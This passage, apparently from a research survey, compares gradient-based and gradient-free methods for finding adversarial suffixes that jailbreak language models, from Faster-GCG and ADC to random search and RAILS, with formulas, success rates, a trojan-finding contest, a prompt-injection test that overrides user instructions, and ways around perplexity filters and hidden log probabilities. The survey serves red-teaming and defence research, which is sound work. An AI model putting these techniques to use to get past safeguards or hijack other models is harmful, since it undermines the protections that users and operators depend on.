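*Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* objects to the time that these extra measurements take. Its own method, MAGIC, changes several tokens in every suffix it tests. It considers only the positions where the current token has a positive slope, and if there are $j$ of them, it changes about $\sqrt j$ at random. With nine such positions, each test changes three tokens. In the paper's comparison on Llama 2-7B-Chat, GCG succeeded on 54% of requests, I-GCG's update rule on 72% and MAGIC on 74%, and MAGIC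 was up to 1.5 times faster than GCG. (The paper's introduction gives 80% for MAGIC, but its table has 74%.)

The same comparison includes MAC, a 2024 method by Zhang and Wei that keeps GCG's single swaps but smooths the gradient over time. If $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$, a smoothed version is

$$m_t=\mu\,m_{t-1}+(1-\mu)\,g_t,$$

where $\mu$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight earlier steps get. The attack builds its shortlists from $m_t$, so a token that looks good at step after step beats one that looks good only once. ARCA had averaged gradients over random tokens for a similar reason. MAC reached 56% on Llama 2, two points more than GCG, which is too small a difference to mean much given how far GCG's results vary from run to run.

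### Fewer and better tests

Probe sampling, another 2024 method, saves time by using a much smaller language model to estimate the loss of candidate suffixes. The attacker can then discard many of them without running the large target model. This works only to the extent that the two models rank the suffixes similarly.

Li and colleagues' Faster-GCG instead tries to choose better swaps to begin with. Because the swap estimate is less reliable over long distances, the method adds a penalty for the distance between the old and new tokens' embeddings to each token's slope:

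$$\hat G_{t,i}=G_{t,i}+\lambda\,\|e_i-e_{x_t}\|.$$

Here $G_{t,i}$ is the slope for token $i$ at position $t$, $e_i$ and $e_{x_t}$ are the embeddings of the new and the current token, and $\lambda$ is 10 in the experiments. A token with a slope of −12 at a distance of 0.9 gets a score of −3, while a token with a slope of −10 at a distance of 0.5 gets −5. The second token now ranks higher, although its slope is less negative.

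To check the penalty, Li and colleagues measured how well the predicted ranking of shortlisted swaps agreed with their true effects. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the score was 0.044 without the penalty and 0.285 with it. The ranking is still poor, but good enough to use. GCG gives every token on a shortlist the same chance of being drawn, while Faster-GCG favours the tokens at the top. With 32 tokens on the list, the first is about 27 times as likely to be drawn as the tenth.

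A search that favours the top of the list can also keep returning to the same suffixes, so Faster-GCG records every suffix it tests and never tests one twice. On Llama 2, it scored 66.0% with all three changes but 42.2% without the record, well below GCG's 58.2%. Plain GCG repeats only about 6% of its tests, because its random draws seldom lead to the same suffix.

The next table shows how much the savings reduced the attacks' effectiveness on Llama 2-7B. The scores are average harmfulness ratings from two language-model judges, based on the best of each attack's ten lowest-loss suffixes for each request.

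| Attack | Swaps tested per step | Score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 512 | 65.5% | 49 minutes |
| GCG | 64 | 58.2% | 7 minutes |
| Probe sampling | 512 | 56.8% | 12 minutes |
| Probe sampling | 64 | 49.4% | 3.4 minutes |
| Faster-GCG | 512 | 67.2% | 49 minutes |
| Faster-GCG | 64 | 66.0% | 7 minutes |

Li and colleagues describe Faster-GCG as eight times more efficient than GCG, which is accurate for this model because it gets the same result with an eighth of the tests. But running GCG with a smaller batch achieves much of the same saving and lowers the success rate by only seven points. GCG with 64 swaps per step is also faster and slightly more successful than probe sampling with 512. A faster attack should have to beat the old one run at a setting that needs less compute, and few of these papers make that comparison.

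Li and colleagues also ran the attacks on newer models, all with 500 steps and 64 swaps per step. They could not run probe sampling on Qwen3.5-4B.

| Model | GCG | I-GCG | Probe sampling | TAO-Attack | Faster-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 58.2% | 89.6% | 49.4% | 68.9% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.7% | 43.1% | 29.4% | 50.1% | 54.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 80.6% | 77.1% | 71.8% | 83.6% | 81.4% |
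| Llama 3.1-8B | 64.5% | 56.1% | 41.5% | 56.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.9% | 58.2% | – | 74.5% | 78.7% |

I-GCG is by far the best attack on Llama 2 but worse than GCG on every other model tested. The version tested used I-GCG's combined swaps along with its special target wording and starting suffix, which may suit Llama 2 in particular. Llama 2 was the standard difficult target for years, so a method that was only better at attacking Llama 2 could look like a better optimiser.

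Faster-GCG beats GCG on all five models, but by less than four percentage points on average (69.5% against 65.8%). The 78.1% in the paper's abstract comes from a version that uses 40 suffix tokens instead of 20 and also places them before the request. But Faster-GCG did much worse than GCG in *Claudini*, which used random strings as targets.

### Ten short runs instead of one long one

All these methods still follow a single suffix from start to finish, although GCG's results depend heavily on luck. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) divides the same 500 steps among several runs. Its method, BOSS, starts with ten 30-step runs, each using different random draws. It then continues the four most promising suffixes for another 50 steps each and chooses the final suffix from all 14 results.

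The attacker wants one suffix that works on many requests, but the usual average loss is a poor guide to how many it works on. Suppose a suffix works on a request whenever the loss for that request is below 1. One suffix has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 1.5 and 1.5 on four requests, and another has a loss of 0.9 on all four. The first has the lower average, 0.8 against 0.9, but works on only two requests, while the second works on all four. BOSS first discards suffixes that bring too few requests below a set loss. It then ranks the rest by a mixture of the ordinary average and the average over the harder half of the requests. In the example, the harder-half average favours the second suffix, at 0.9 against 1.5.

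Xiao and colleagues optimised suffixes on 20 requests and tested them on 200. On Llama 2-7B-Chat, BOSS raised GCG's success rate from 43.7% to 78.7% and I-GCG's from 29.8% to 66.8%. Much of the gain came from choosing better among suffixes the search had already found. When BOSS used its new criteria only to decide which runs to continue, and chose the final suffix by average loss, the rate was 55.0%.

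The search time fell from 471 to 195 minutes, which is puzzling because both versions make 500 updates. Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop only to the staged structure of the search.

The suffixes made on Llama 2 with BOSS also worked on 80.5% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 56.7% of requests to a Gemini 2.5 model. GCG without BOSS reached 43.3% and 44.8% on these two models. These rates may be high partly because Xiao and colleagues added a handwritten instruction to every request, telling the model how to begin its reply. Their scores therefore measure the combined effect of the instruction and the optimised string. The comparison between GCG and BOSS is still fair because both used the same instruction.

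### Relaxations that end in real tokens

Two papers in 2024 showed that a search over mixtures of tokens can work if it moves towards single tokens before the end. Earlier results had suggested that an attacker had to search over real tokens, because GBDA and PEZ had failed against chat models in 2023 while GCG had succeeded.

Geisler and colleagues went back to projected gradient descent, the standard attack on image classifiers. Their attack optimises the same kind of table as GBDA, but the entries are the tokens' shares of the mixture themselves, so every row must contain non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Each step goes as follows:

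1. Compute the gradient of the loss for the table and move every entry a little in the direction that lowers the loss.
2. Replace each row with the closest valid mixture.
3. If a row is still spread over too many tokens, concentrate it.
4. Read off the token with the largest share in each row, measure the loss of this real text, and remember the best text so far.

Step 2 subtracts the same number $\psi$ from every entry in the row and sets negative results to zero:

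$$p_i=\max(s_i-\psi,\,0),\qquad\text{with }\psi\text{ chosen so that }\sum_i p_i=1.$$

For example, suppose the gradient step leaves a row with 0.9 for "all", 0.4 for "the" and −0.1 for "your". Subtracting 0.15 from each entry and setting the negative result to 0 gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so "your" drops out of the mixture. GBDA's softmax can't remove a token this way because it gives every token a positive share.

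Step 3 measures how spread out a row is by $1-\sum_i p_i^2$, which is 0 for a single token. The row in the example scores 0.375. If the limit is 0.18, the attack changes the row to 0.9 and 0.1, which is further from an even split. In one example on Falcon-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, the steps together narrowed the choice from about 65,000 tokens per position to about ten. The zeros seem to matter more than the limit, because Geisler and colleagues credit most of the improvement over GBDA to the way they represent the mixtures, and the limit lowered the final loss only from 0.085 to 0.078.

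After 60 seconds per request on Vicuna-7B, projected gradient descent succeeded on 87% of requests, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%. An attack counted as successful if the reply contained no refusal phrases. Projected gradient descent ran 25 requests in parallel, so its time per request is an average. Chacko and colleagues later found it less successful than GCG on all five models they tested under their stricter threshold. On Falcon-7B-Instruct, for instance, its success rate was 19%, compared with 45.5% for GCG. Under the looser threshold, it was slightly ahead of GCG on Vicuna, with 29.5% against 25.5%, and behind on the other four models. Geisler and colleagues had warned that the attack sometimes takes many steps to find a better real text, and that working text is much harder to find than a working mixture of tokens.

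### Letting the mixtures narrow as the attack succeeds

Hu and colleagues' method, ADC, starts with completely free mixtures and narrows them only as fast as the attack can bear. After each gradient step, the search counts how many tokens of the target the model would still get wrong. It then lets each position keep about

$$S=\exp(\text{number of wrong target tokens})$$

tokens and removes the rest. With 11 wrong tokens, $S$ is about 60,000, more than Llama 2's whole vocabulary, so there is no restriction at all. With two wrong tokens, each position keeps about seven. With one, $S$ is 2.7, and the attack lets 14 of the 20 positions keep three tokens and the other six keep two. When the model gets every target token right, $S$ is 1 and the mixtures have become ordinary text.

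ADC's gradual schedule addresses the problem in the example of the square with a pit inside it, where gradient descent found a point with a low loss and no good token nearby. By the time ADC has to choose single tokens, the mixtures are already close to them, so the final rounding changes little. Hu and colleagues tested whether the schedule was needed by fixing the number of tokens per position throughout the search. On Llama 2, the success rate was 29.0% with one token, 62.3% with two and 0.0% with three, compared with 96.2% for the gradual version.

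ADC also avoids a problem with GBDA's softmax. The gradient that reaches a token's score through a softmax is proportional to the token's current share, so a token whose share is almost zero hardly responds and rarely comes back. ADC adjusts the shares directly, so a token it has removed can return at the next step. It also carries over 99% of the previous movement as momentum. Without momentum, success on Llama 2 fell to 4.0%.

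Each step requires two forward passes and one backward pass, which Hu and colleagues count as three runs of the model. With 16 starting points and up to 5,000 steps each, that makes at most 240,000 runs, or 93% of GCG's maximum. A second version, ADC+, uses eight starting points. If they all fail, it runs GCG for 100 steps from the best result.

| Test | GCG | ADC | ADC+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, Llama 2-7B-Chat | 53.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% |
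| Exact strings, Llama 2-7B-Chat | 41.3% | 32.6% | 75.4% |
| Exact strings, Vicuna-7B | 90.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Exact strings, Zephyr-7B | 52.4% | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| Maximum computation, relative to GCG | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.67 |

ADC's relaxation is weak on the exact strings on Llama 2, where it does worse than GCG. Hu and colleagues say that ADC slows down once the loss is low. GCG is good at that stage because it can test single swaps exactly. The combination beats both methods with two thirds of the computation, which suggests that the two kinds of search have different strengths and that choosing between them was partly unnecessary.

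ADC's lead on harmful requests may also be partly due to its number of attempts. It checks for success after every step from every starting point, up to 80,000 times per request, while GCG produces one new suffix to check at each of 500 steps.

Chacko and colleagues use a simpler method. They optimise the embeddings directly, with a penalty that pulls them towards the vocabulary's average embedding, near which most real tokens lie, and then round to the nearest token. They report that this is two orders of magnitude faster than GCG and more successful on Llama 2. However, *Claudini* found that, at equal compute on random target strings, it did much worse than GCG, while ADC and projected gradient descent did about as well as GCG.

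### Looking past the first words of the reply

The attacks so far mostly keep GCG's target prefix, although a model can produce it and still give no help. In the film example, a reply that gives away the ending and three vague paragraphs about endings in general can have equally low loss.

The easiest remedy is a better target. AdvPrefix (Zhu et al., 2025) chooses the opening separately for each model, instead of using "Sure, here is" for all of them. An opening that the model is already likely to produce is easier to elicit, and some openings lead to a full answer more reliably than others. This requires some preparation for each model. The search itself is unchanged and still scores only the opening.

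Yang and colleagues' method, GJO, loosens the target by dropping constraints they consider superfluous, namely those on the pattern of the reply and on the last tokens of the target. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, GJO suffixes made on Llama 2 worked on that model 64.3% of the time, compared with 43.7% for GCG suffixes. On seven other models, the GJO suffixes had an average success rate of 59.1%, compared with 52.5% for GCG. Loosening the target therefore improved transfer somewhat, but it improved success on the source model much more.

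A more ambitious remedy is to score what the model actually writes. This creates a mathematical problem, because the reply consists of tokens that the program has already drawn, and no gradient passes from a judge's score back through the draw. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), also from Geisler's group, takes its solution from reinforcement learning. If $R(y)$ is the judge's score for reply $y$ to input $x$, the standard REINFORCE formula gives the gradient of the average score as

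$$\nabla\,\mathbb E_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(y)\big]=\mathbb E_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x)\big].$$

Computing the right-hand side requires only the score of each reply and the gradient of its log probability, which a language model can supply. Suppose the film model writes three replies. One refuses, one says "Sure" and then declines, and one reveals the ending. If the judge scores them 0, 0 and 1, only the third contributes, so the search makes that reply more likely and gives the second no credit for opening with "Sure".

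The weakness is that early in an attack, every reply may be a refusal, which makes all the scores 0 and the gradient 0 too. According to *Claudini*, the attack therefore combines a random reply with three others at each step: an initial one, the one the model is most likely to give and a harmful one. It also scores the replies at several lengths.

This makes each step take much more compute. The model writes out replies, a second model judges them, and the search tests each candidate suffix against several replies instead of one target. With 512 candidates and four replies, a step needs 2,048 evaluations, compared with 512 for GCG. When *Claudini* adapted the method to its own tests, it went back to testing each candidate against one target, which cut the compute per step to about a quarter. It also removed the judge, so the method's low rank there is weak evidence of how well it jailbreaks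 a model.

### Scoring the whole reply, without a gradient

*ECHO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) solved the same problem without using gradients. The attack makes small changes to the wording of a request, such as replacing a word with a synonym or swapping two neighbouring words. It sends each version to the model, scores the whole reply for harmfulness from 0 to 1, and continues from the ten highest-scoring versions.

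A large language model would be too slow to judge the replies, since a single attack can involve hundreds of them, so Wu and colleagues trained a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. They collected 29,744 replies from real jailbreak attempts, had three larger models rate each one, and trained the small model to predict the average rating. Its score is graded because the search must compare failed attempts by how close they came to succeeding.

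They then ran the same search with four scores on 100 requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat. The success rates come from the HarmBench classifier, which the search did not use.

| Score that guides the search | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 1% |
| Share of the request's words that appear in the reply | 2% |
| Probability of "Sure, here is" | 8% |
| Harmfulness of the whole reply | 59% |

Only the score changes between the rows, so this is good evidence that the prefix is a poor guide for this kind of search, though not that it is a poor guide in general. ADC used a prefix target and reached 96.2% on the same model, also by the HarmBench classifier. A gradient search can change 20 tokens to anything in the vocabulary and make the prefix very likely, whereas ECHO can only rephrase the request. With such small changes, a slight increase in the probability of "Sure" may mean very little.

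Optimising against one automated judge can also produce replies that automated judges wrongly rate as successes. To check for this, Wu and colleagues had two people rate 200 replies without seeing the automated scores. The two raters counted 70.5% and 72.5% as successes, compared with 71.0% for the classifier.

ECHO needs up to 1,000 replies per request, and 877 on average. On the same hardware, it took 82 seconds per request, compared with 126 for GCG, so generating full replies doesn't necessarily make an attack slow on a small model. Against a commercial service, an attacker would have to pay for those replies and might be noticed. The attacker could instead reuse prompts already optimised on another model, but these did poorly on GPT-5.4, where 25 prompts per request had a success rate of 10.0%.

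### The same search with other goals

Nothing in GCG depends on the target being harmful, and researchers have used it and its successors for quite different purposes.

*Claudini* tested prompt injection on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model that its developers had trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. In each test, the user gives an ordinary instruction and the untrusted text contains an optimised string of 20 tokens. The attack succeeds if the model replies "Hacked" instead of doing what the user asked. The best published method, after automatic tuning of its settings, succeeded in 82% of cases. An optimised string in untrusted text can therefore override the user's instruction even in a model trained to resist this.

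*Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack meant to waste the operator's computing power by making a reasoning model write more. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each step uses computing power. The attack uses GCG to find a ten-token suffix for each question, with a loss that has three parts. The first part rewards a very long target reply, but counts only the 1% of its tokens that depend most on the question, since the model would write most of the others anyway. The second rewards words such as "Wait" that tend to start a new line of thought. The third penalises the markers that end the reasoning and the answer.

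On school mathematics problems, the average length of the reasoning grew from 574 to 1,914 tokens on one small model and from 169 to 1,531 on another. The complete replies grew less, by factors of about 2.5 and 3.6, because the final answers became shorter. Accuracy rose from 70% to 92% on the first model and from 82% to 88% on the second, so an operator who watched only for wrong answers would miss the attack. The accuracy figures are rough because there were only 50 questions.

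Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) used optimised prompts to test whether a model has memorised a text. Their measure, in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, is the length of the text divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. If a six-token prompt produces a 24-token quotation, the ratio is 4, and most of the quotation must have come from the model. A prompt as long as the text is not evidence of memorisation, because it could simply contain the text. *Claudini* cites this work for the point that random token strings are incompressible, which makes them useful for comparing optimisers, since a model cannot have learned them in advance. The measure understates memorisation if the optimiser misses a shorter prompt, so a better attack can reveal memorisation that a weaker one missed.

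## Since late 2023: Search without gradients

An attacker who can't compute gradients can still change a string, send it to the model and check whether the result improved. In February 2023, five months before GCG, *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* used this kind of search to make a text generator produce irrelevant text or switch to another language. Later attacks used such searches to overcome models' refusals. By January 2026, one of them had roughly matched GCG on Llama 2 with the same number of tests.

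### Propose, measure, keep

Random search is the simplest version:

1. Start with any suffix and measure its score, such as the log probability that the reply begins with "Sure".
2. Replace a randomly chosen token with a random token from the vocabulary.
3. Send the new string to the model and measure its score.
4. If the score is higher, keep the new string. Otherwise go back to the old one.
5. Repeat from step 2.

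Take the model that refuses to give away film endings, with an invented four-word suffix and invented scores:

| Query | Change | Log probability of "Sure" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | "lamp river seven door" | −6.9 | – |
| 1 | "river" becomes "green" | −7.4 | Undo |
| 2 | "seven" becomes "blue" | −5.2 | Keep |
| 3 | "lamp" becomes "often" | −4.6 | Keep |

The suffix is now "often river blue door", and the probability of "Sure" has risen from 0.1% to 1%. A real search finds improvements much less often. If one random swap in 200 helps, each improvement takes about 200 queries.

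Random search differs from guessing because it keeps the changes that improve the score. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) uses a baseline called RandomToken, which guesses by redrawing every token in the suffix at each attempt. Suppose a suffix has four positions, and a random token has a 1 in 100 chance of being right at each one. Getting all four right in a single draw takes 100 million attempts on average. Random search needs about 830, provided the score rises with each right token.

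Unlike GCG, random search never accepts a worse string, so it can get stuck on a string that no single swap improves. The usual remedy is to restart the search.

### A prompt written by hand and a suffix found by chance

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) combined random search with a long hand-written prompt, which was sometimes adapted to the target model. The attack put each request into the prompt, then used random search to change a 25-token suffix and raise the log probability of an agreeing first token, such as "Sure". Each search could run for 10,000 steps and restart up to ten times, so a request could use at most 100,000 queries, less than half as many as a standard GCG run.

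They used 50 requests from AdvBench, with GPT-4 as the judge. The final version of the paper reports a 100% success rate on Vicuna, Mistral, Phi-3, Nemotron, three sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and a model trained to resist GCG.

The contribution of random search varied by model. It added nothing on GPT-3.5, where the hand-written prompt alone succeeded every time. On Gemma-7B, it raised the success rate from 20% with the prompt alone to 84%, and on Llama 2-7B from 0% to 50%. Starting the search from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request raised the rate to 100% on both Gemma and Llama 2.

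So the search was essential on the better-defended models, but the headline figure combines the effects of the two ingredients, whose shares differ from model to model. The figure is also generous, because a request counts as broken if any restart works, and because the attack uses the judge to decide when it has succeeded, so the judge's mistakes can inflate the result. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) reports lower rates for the same attack, 82.0% on Llama 2-7B and 95.0% on Llama 3-8B, using a different set of requests and a trained classifier as judge. These rates are still far above GCG's 43.9% and 9.0%.

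### First place in a contest to find hidden strings

The same team used random search to win a contest at SaTML 2024, a conference on trustworthy machine learning. As Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe in *Competition Report*, the organisers trained five copies of Llama 2-7B to refuse harmful requests, but planted a secret string, called a trojan, in each. When the trojan follows a request, the model complies. For each model, contestants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the replies as harmful as possible across a set of requests. A separate reward model scored the replies, with lower scores for more harmful ones.

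The average reward, summed over the five models, was 12.0 with no trojan and −37.7 with the planted ones. Of the 12 teams, the winners reached −33.4, the runner-up −29.7 and the third-placed team −20.4.

This is close to the search for a universal jailbreak, since one suffix has to work on many requests. Random search also had the practical advantage that it could use the reward directly. The reward depends on finished replies, so contestants couldn't compute its gradient, and the third-placed team replaced the reward with the probability of known harmful replies.

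In one respect the contest was easier than jailbreaking, because everyone knew that a working string existed. Contestants could also compare the five models for clues. The winners found random search over the full vocabulary of 32,001 tokens very inefficient, so they first looked for the tokens whose embeddings differed most between the models, because they expected training to have moved the planted tokens furthest. This left 33 to 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. With 50 candidates and five positions, there are about 300 million possible strings, compared with more than $10^{22}$ for the full vocabulary. Rando and colleagues point out that attackers will rarely have several closely related models to compare.

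On two models the winners also used gradients to narrow the candidates to 1,024 tokens, much as GCG does. One of the resulting strings scored −7.1, better than the planted trojan's −5.2, and shared no tokens with it. The result is good evidence for random search over a well-chosen shortlist, but weaker evidence for searching without gradients, because the winners still used them on two models.

### Better guesses than a random token

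Random search wastes most of its queries on useless swaps, and its rivals try to propose better ones.

*AutoDAN* (2023) uses a genetic algorithm to search for readable prompts. It starts from a hand-written jailbreak and has a language model write variations on it. In each round it scores all the prompts, keeps the best, and produces new ones by combining parts of good prompts and rewording others. It stops when the target model's reply contains no phrase from a list of refusals. Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, paid $10.25 for GPT-4 to do the rewording in attacks on 50 requests, with two minutes for each.

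Their own attack, BEAST, starts from the bare request and writes the suffix from left to right. If it is keeping 15 unfinished suffixes, it draws 15 possible next tokens for each from the model's predictions, which gives 225 longer suffixes. It measures the loss of each, keeps the best 15 and moves on to the next position. A 40-token suffix takes about 8,800 loss measurements, a small fraction of the number GCG uses.

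On Vicuna-7B, BEAST succeeded on 89% of requests with one minute per request and 98% with 2.65 minutes. A gradient-based attack that also aims for readable text reached 20% in one minute. On Llama 2-7B, however, BEAST reached only 9% in one minute and 12% in two. One likely weakness is that it can't go back and change early tokens. *FLRT* (2024) also takes its suggestions from a language model, but inserts, deletes and swaps tokens at random positions. BEAST also needs the model to continue an unfinished user message, but a chat service normally closes the message before the model sees it. The attack therefore suits models that the attacker can run.

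Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, use a second, local model to reduce the number of queries to the target. Each step of their attack makes 8,192 random changes to a string, scores them on the local model, and sends only the best 32 to the target. The local model, Mistral 7B, had no safety training, so strings optimised on it alone would be poor jailbreaks, but it only had to predict roughly which changes would help.

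They set the attack a harder task than most: making GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct output 574 harmful strings exactly. With a budget of at most 20 cents per string, it succeeded on 86.0%, and the whole experiment cost $80. Here too, success depended heavily on the starting point. They began with a prompt that repeated the wanted text, which produced 28% of the strings before any search. When they started from random tokens instead, the attack succeeded on only two of the first 20 strings. AutoDAN, which rewrites prompts more coarsely, produced one of the 574 strings on Vicuna, although its prompts were more than three times as long.

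Nurlanov and colleagues' attack, RAILS, needs neither a hand-written prompt nor a second model. It tests 1,024 random swaps per step and moves to the best, so it is close to GCG without the gradient. It also saves every string it tests. At the end it picks 50 strings with the lowest loss and 50 from other points in the search, tries all 100 on the model, and keeps up to 20 that a classifier judges successful. The next table gives success rates from their paper, which took the other attacks' figures from earlier work.

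| Attack | Starts from | Needs | Vicuna-7B | Llama 2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Arbitrary tokens | Weights | 90.2% | 43.9% |
| AutoDAN | Hand-written jailbreaks | Log probabilities, a model to reword prompts | 90.2% | 2.4% |
| BEAST | The bare request | Log probabilities, continuations of unfinished messages | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| Random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues | Hand-written prompt | Log probability of the first token | 82.9% | 82.0% |
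| RAILS | Arbitrary tokens | Log probabilities | 100.0% | 90.2% |

BEAST's 12.2% success rate on Vicuna is hard to reconcile with the 89% its inventors report. They used a lenient test, counting an attack as successful if any of five replies contained no refusal phrase, but human raters also judged 96% of 50 Vicuna replies to be successful. The two evaluations also used different requests, which may explain some of the gap.

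RAILS can check 100 strings before choosing which to use, which gives it an advantage in this table that is unrelated to gradients. It also needs many tests. On Llama 2, the first success took 173 steps on average, or about 177,000 tests, compared with about 12,000 tests on Vicuna.

### How much the gradient was worth

Nurlanov and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison on Llama 2. They gave GCG and a stripped-down, random-search version of RAILS the same 20-token suffix, about 250,000 tests and one final string. GCG succeeded on 45% (±5 points) of requests and the random version on 42% (±4). RAILS reached 78% when it tried candidates from its saved history on the model before choosing the final string. They conclude that closing the gap between a low loss and a harmful reply matters more than having gradients. That may well be right for this model, but they didn't give GCG the same selection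 step, which would probably have improved its results too.

Hayase and colleagues measured how much GCG's gradient and its search each contribute when making Vicuna-7B output exact strings. They first improved the search. GCG spreads its tests evenly over the positions, whereas their version tries one swap at each position and then makes further tests where the loss fell most. With swaps chosen by gradient, this needed about half as many tests as GCG for the same success rate. With random swaps, it still beat GCG by about 30%. If that means 30% fewer tests, an attack that takes GCG 1,000 tests would take the improved search 500 with gradients and 700 without, so removing the gradient adds fewer tests than the better choice of positions saves.

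The number of swaps tested helps explain why random swaps do so well. Suppose one in 200 shortlisted swaps helps, compared with one in 400 from the whole vocabulary. The gradient then doubles the chance that any one test finds a helpful swap, but a batch of 512 contains at least one 92% of the time with the gradient and 72% without it. The shortlist can also leave out useful tokens, as Cardoso and colleagues found.

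GBDA and PEZ, which used gradients but didn't test individual swaps, almost never broke a chat model in July 2023. Random search works by testing swaps without gradients. GCG's strength therefore seems to come mostly from testing many candidates exactly, with the gradient mainly reducing the number of tests needed. Other attacks can work without exact tests, as ADC later did.

That saving can still decide which attack is best. In the *Claudini* comparison on random target strings, which included gradient-free attacks, the strongest published method was a version of I-GCG, which uses gradients. A very low loss matters more for random strings than for jailbreaks, which may succeed well before the loss gets that low, so a better optimiser should show more of its advantage on random strings.

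### When a service hides log probabilities

All these searches depend on a score that shows whether a failed attempt came closer to succeeding. Log probabilities provide such a score, but services have restricted access to them. According to Hayase and colleagues, OpenAI stopped returning log probabilities for user-supplied text around September 2023, which removed the direct way to score a chosen reply. Hayase and colleagues could still reconstruct the score from other features, at a higher cost. A change in March 2024 blocked that method too, and by May only a much more expensive one remained.

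If a service returns scores for only the 20 most likely next tokens, an attacker can still use them to compare suffixes as long as "Sure" is among the 20. If it isn't, the attacker can't tell which suffixes work better. A hand-written prompt also helps here, because it can make "Sure" likely enough to appear on the list.

Small random variations in the scores do little to stop the search. When Hayase and colleagues scored the same prompt 1,000 times on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, the loss had a standard deviation of 0.068, while the best and worst strings their search was keeping usually differed in loss by at least 3. The variation did make the results less repeatable. About 90% of the successful prompts worked a second time.

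The film example becomes much harder when the attacker sees only the text of the replies. A new suffix that raises the probability of "Sure" from 0.1% to 1% clearly improves the log probability, but the attacker still sees a refusal nearly every time. Telling the new suffix from the old one would take hundreds of replies at every step of the search. A judge that grades whole replies, as in ECHO, can provide another score, but only if some failed replies are visibly closer to success than others.

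The attacker can also optimise a string on open models and hope that it transfers, but this loses precision. In Hayase and colleagues' tests, strings that GCG optimised on Vicuna-13B never made Vicuna-7B produce an exact target. Their own attack, which used Vicuna-13B as a guide and log probabilities from Vicuna-7B, succeeded 38.8% of the time.

For ordinary requests, searching without gradients can help attacks transfer to other models. RAILS needs only a loss from each model, so unlike GCG it can optimise one string on models with different vocabularies. Nurlanov and colleagues optimised strings on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen together, then tried up to 20 strings per request on closed models. They succeeded on 82.9% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 51.2% of requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro. With strings optimised on only the best single source model for each target, the rates were 70.7% and 31.7%.

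On GPT-4 Turbo the same three models gave only 12.2%, slightly less than Llama 2 alone. Replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3 raised this to 22.0%, which the paper attributes to a more diverse set of vocabularies, but lowered the rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 61.0%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 41 requests, so the improvement on GPT-4 Turbo would be four requests. All three closed models were at least a year and a half old when the paper appeared, so these rates are weak evidence of how well such strings would work on the chatbots of 2026.

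## Since September 2023: Defences and the attacks adapted to them

Two months after GCG appeared, Neel Jain and colleagues tested the main kinds of image defence against it in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. Most image defences had failed once attackers adapted to them, but several simple ones stopped GCG. Jain and colleagues attributed this to the weakness of text optimisers. GCG already has to run the model hundreds of thousands of times, and a suffix that must also get past a defence is harder to find. They left open whether better optimisers would remove the defenders' advantage.

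### Rejecting improbable text

The simplest of these defences uses a language model's own probabilities. The perplexity of a text $X$ measures how improbable the model finds its tokens on average:

$$\log \mathrm{ppl}(X)=-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{i}\log p(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1}).$$

A filter rejects any message whose perplexity is above a set threshold. GCG suffixes have high perplexity because the search may use any token in the vocabulary and its loss does not reward readable text. For example, a request of ten tokens with a probability of 0.1 each has a perplexity of 10. Adding a suffix of 20 tokens with a probability of 1 in 100,000 each raises the perplexity of the whole message to about 4,600.

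Averaging over a long message can hide the suffix. With 200 ordinary tokens before the same suffix, the perplexity is only 23. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a windowed filter, which splits the message into chunks of ten tokens and rejects it if any chunk is too improbable.

The threshold was the highest perplexity among AdvBench's unaltered requests. At that setting, the windowed perplexity filter caught every GCG attack on five open models, but it also flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions. That is too many for any service to reject, though it could send them for a further check.

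An attacker who knows about the filter can add perplexity to the loss. When Jain and colleagues did this, GCG could not both break the model and keep perplexity low. At the highest perplexity weight that still allowed the attack to work at all, only 20% of its suffixes passed the windowed filter. Ten-token suffixes broke the model more often than 20-token suffixes (52% against 32%) and passed the filter more often (32% against 17%). The large effect of a setting as simple as length suggested that the search was at fault and that readable suffixes might exist.

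### Suffixes that read like ordinary text

A month later, Sicheng Zhu and colleagues published a gradient attack that finds such suffixes. They named it *AutoDAN*, the same name as the unrelated genetic algorithm. GCG has trouble with readability because it draws up its shortlists by gradient alone, and hardly any readable tokens get onto them. The new attack counts readability both in the shortlist and in the exact check that follows. It also writes the suffix from left to right, as a language model writes text. If $q$ is the request, $s$ the suffix so far and $y$ the target prefix, the exact score of a new token $x$ is

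$$w\,\log p(y\mid q,s,x)+\log p(x\mid q,s).$$

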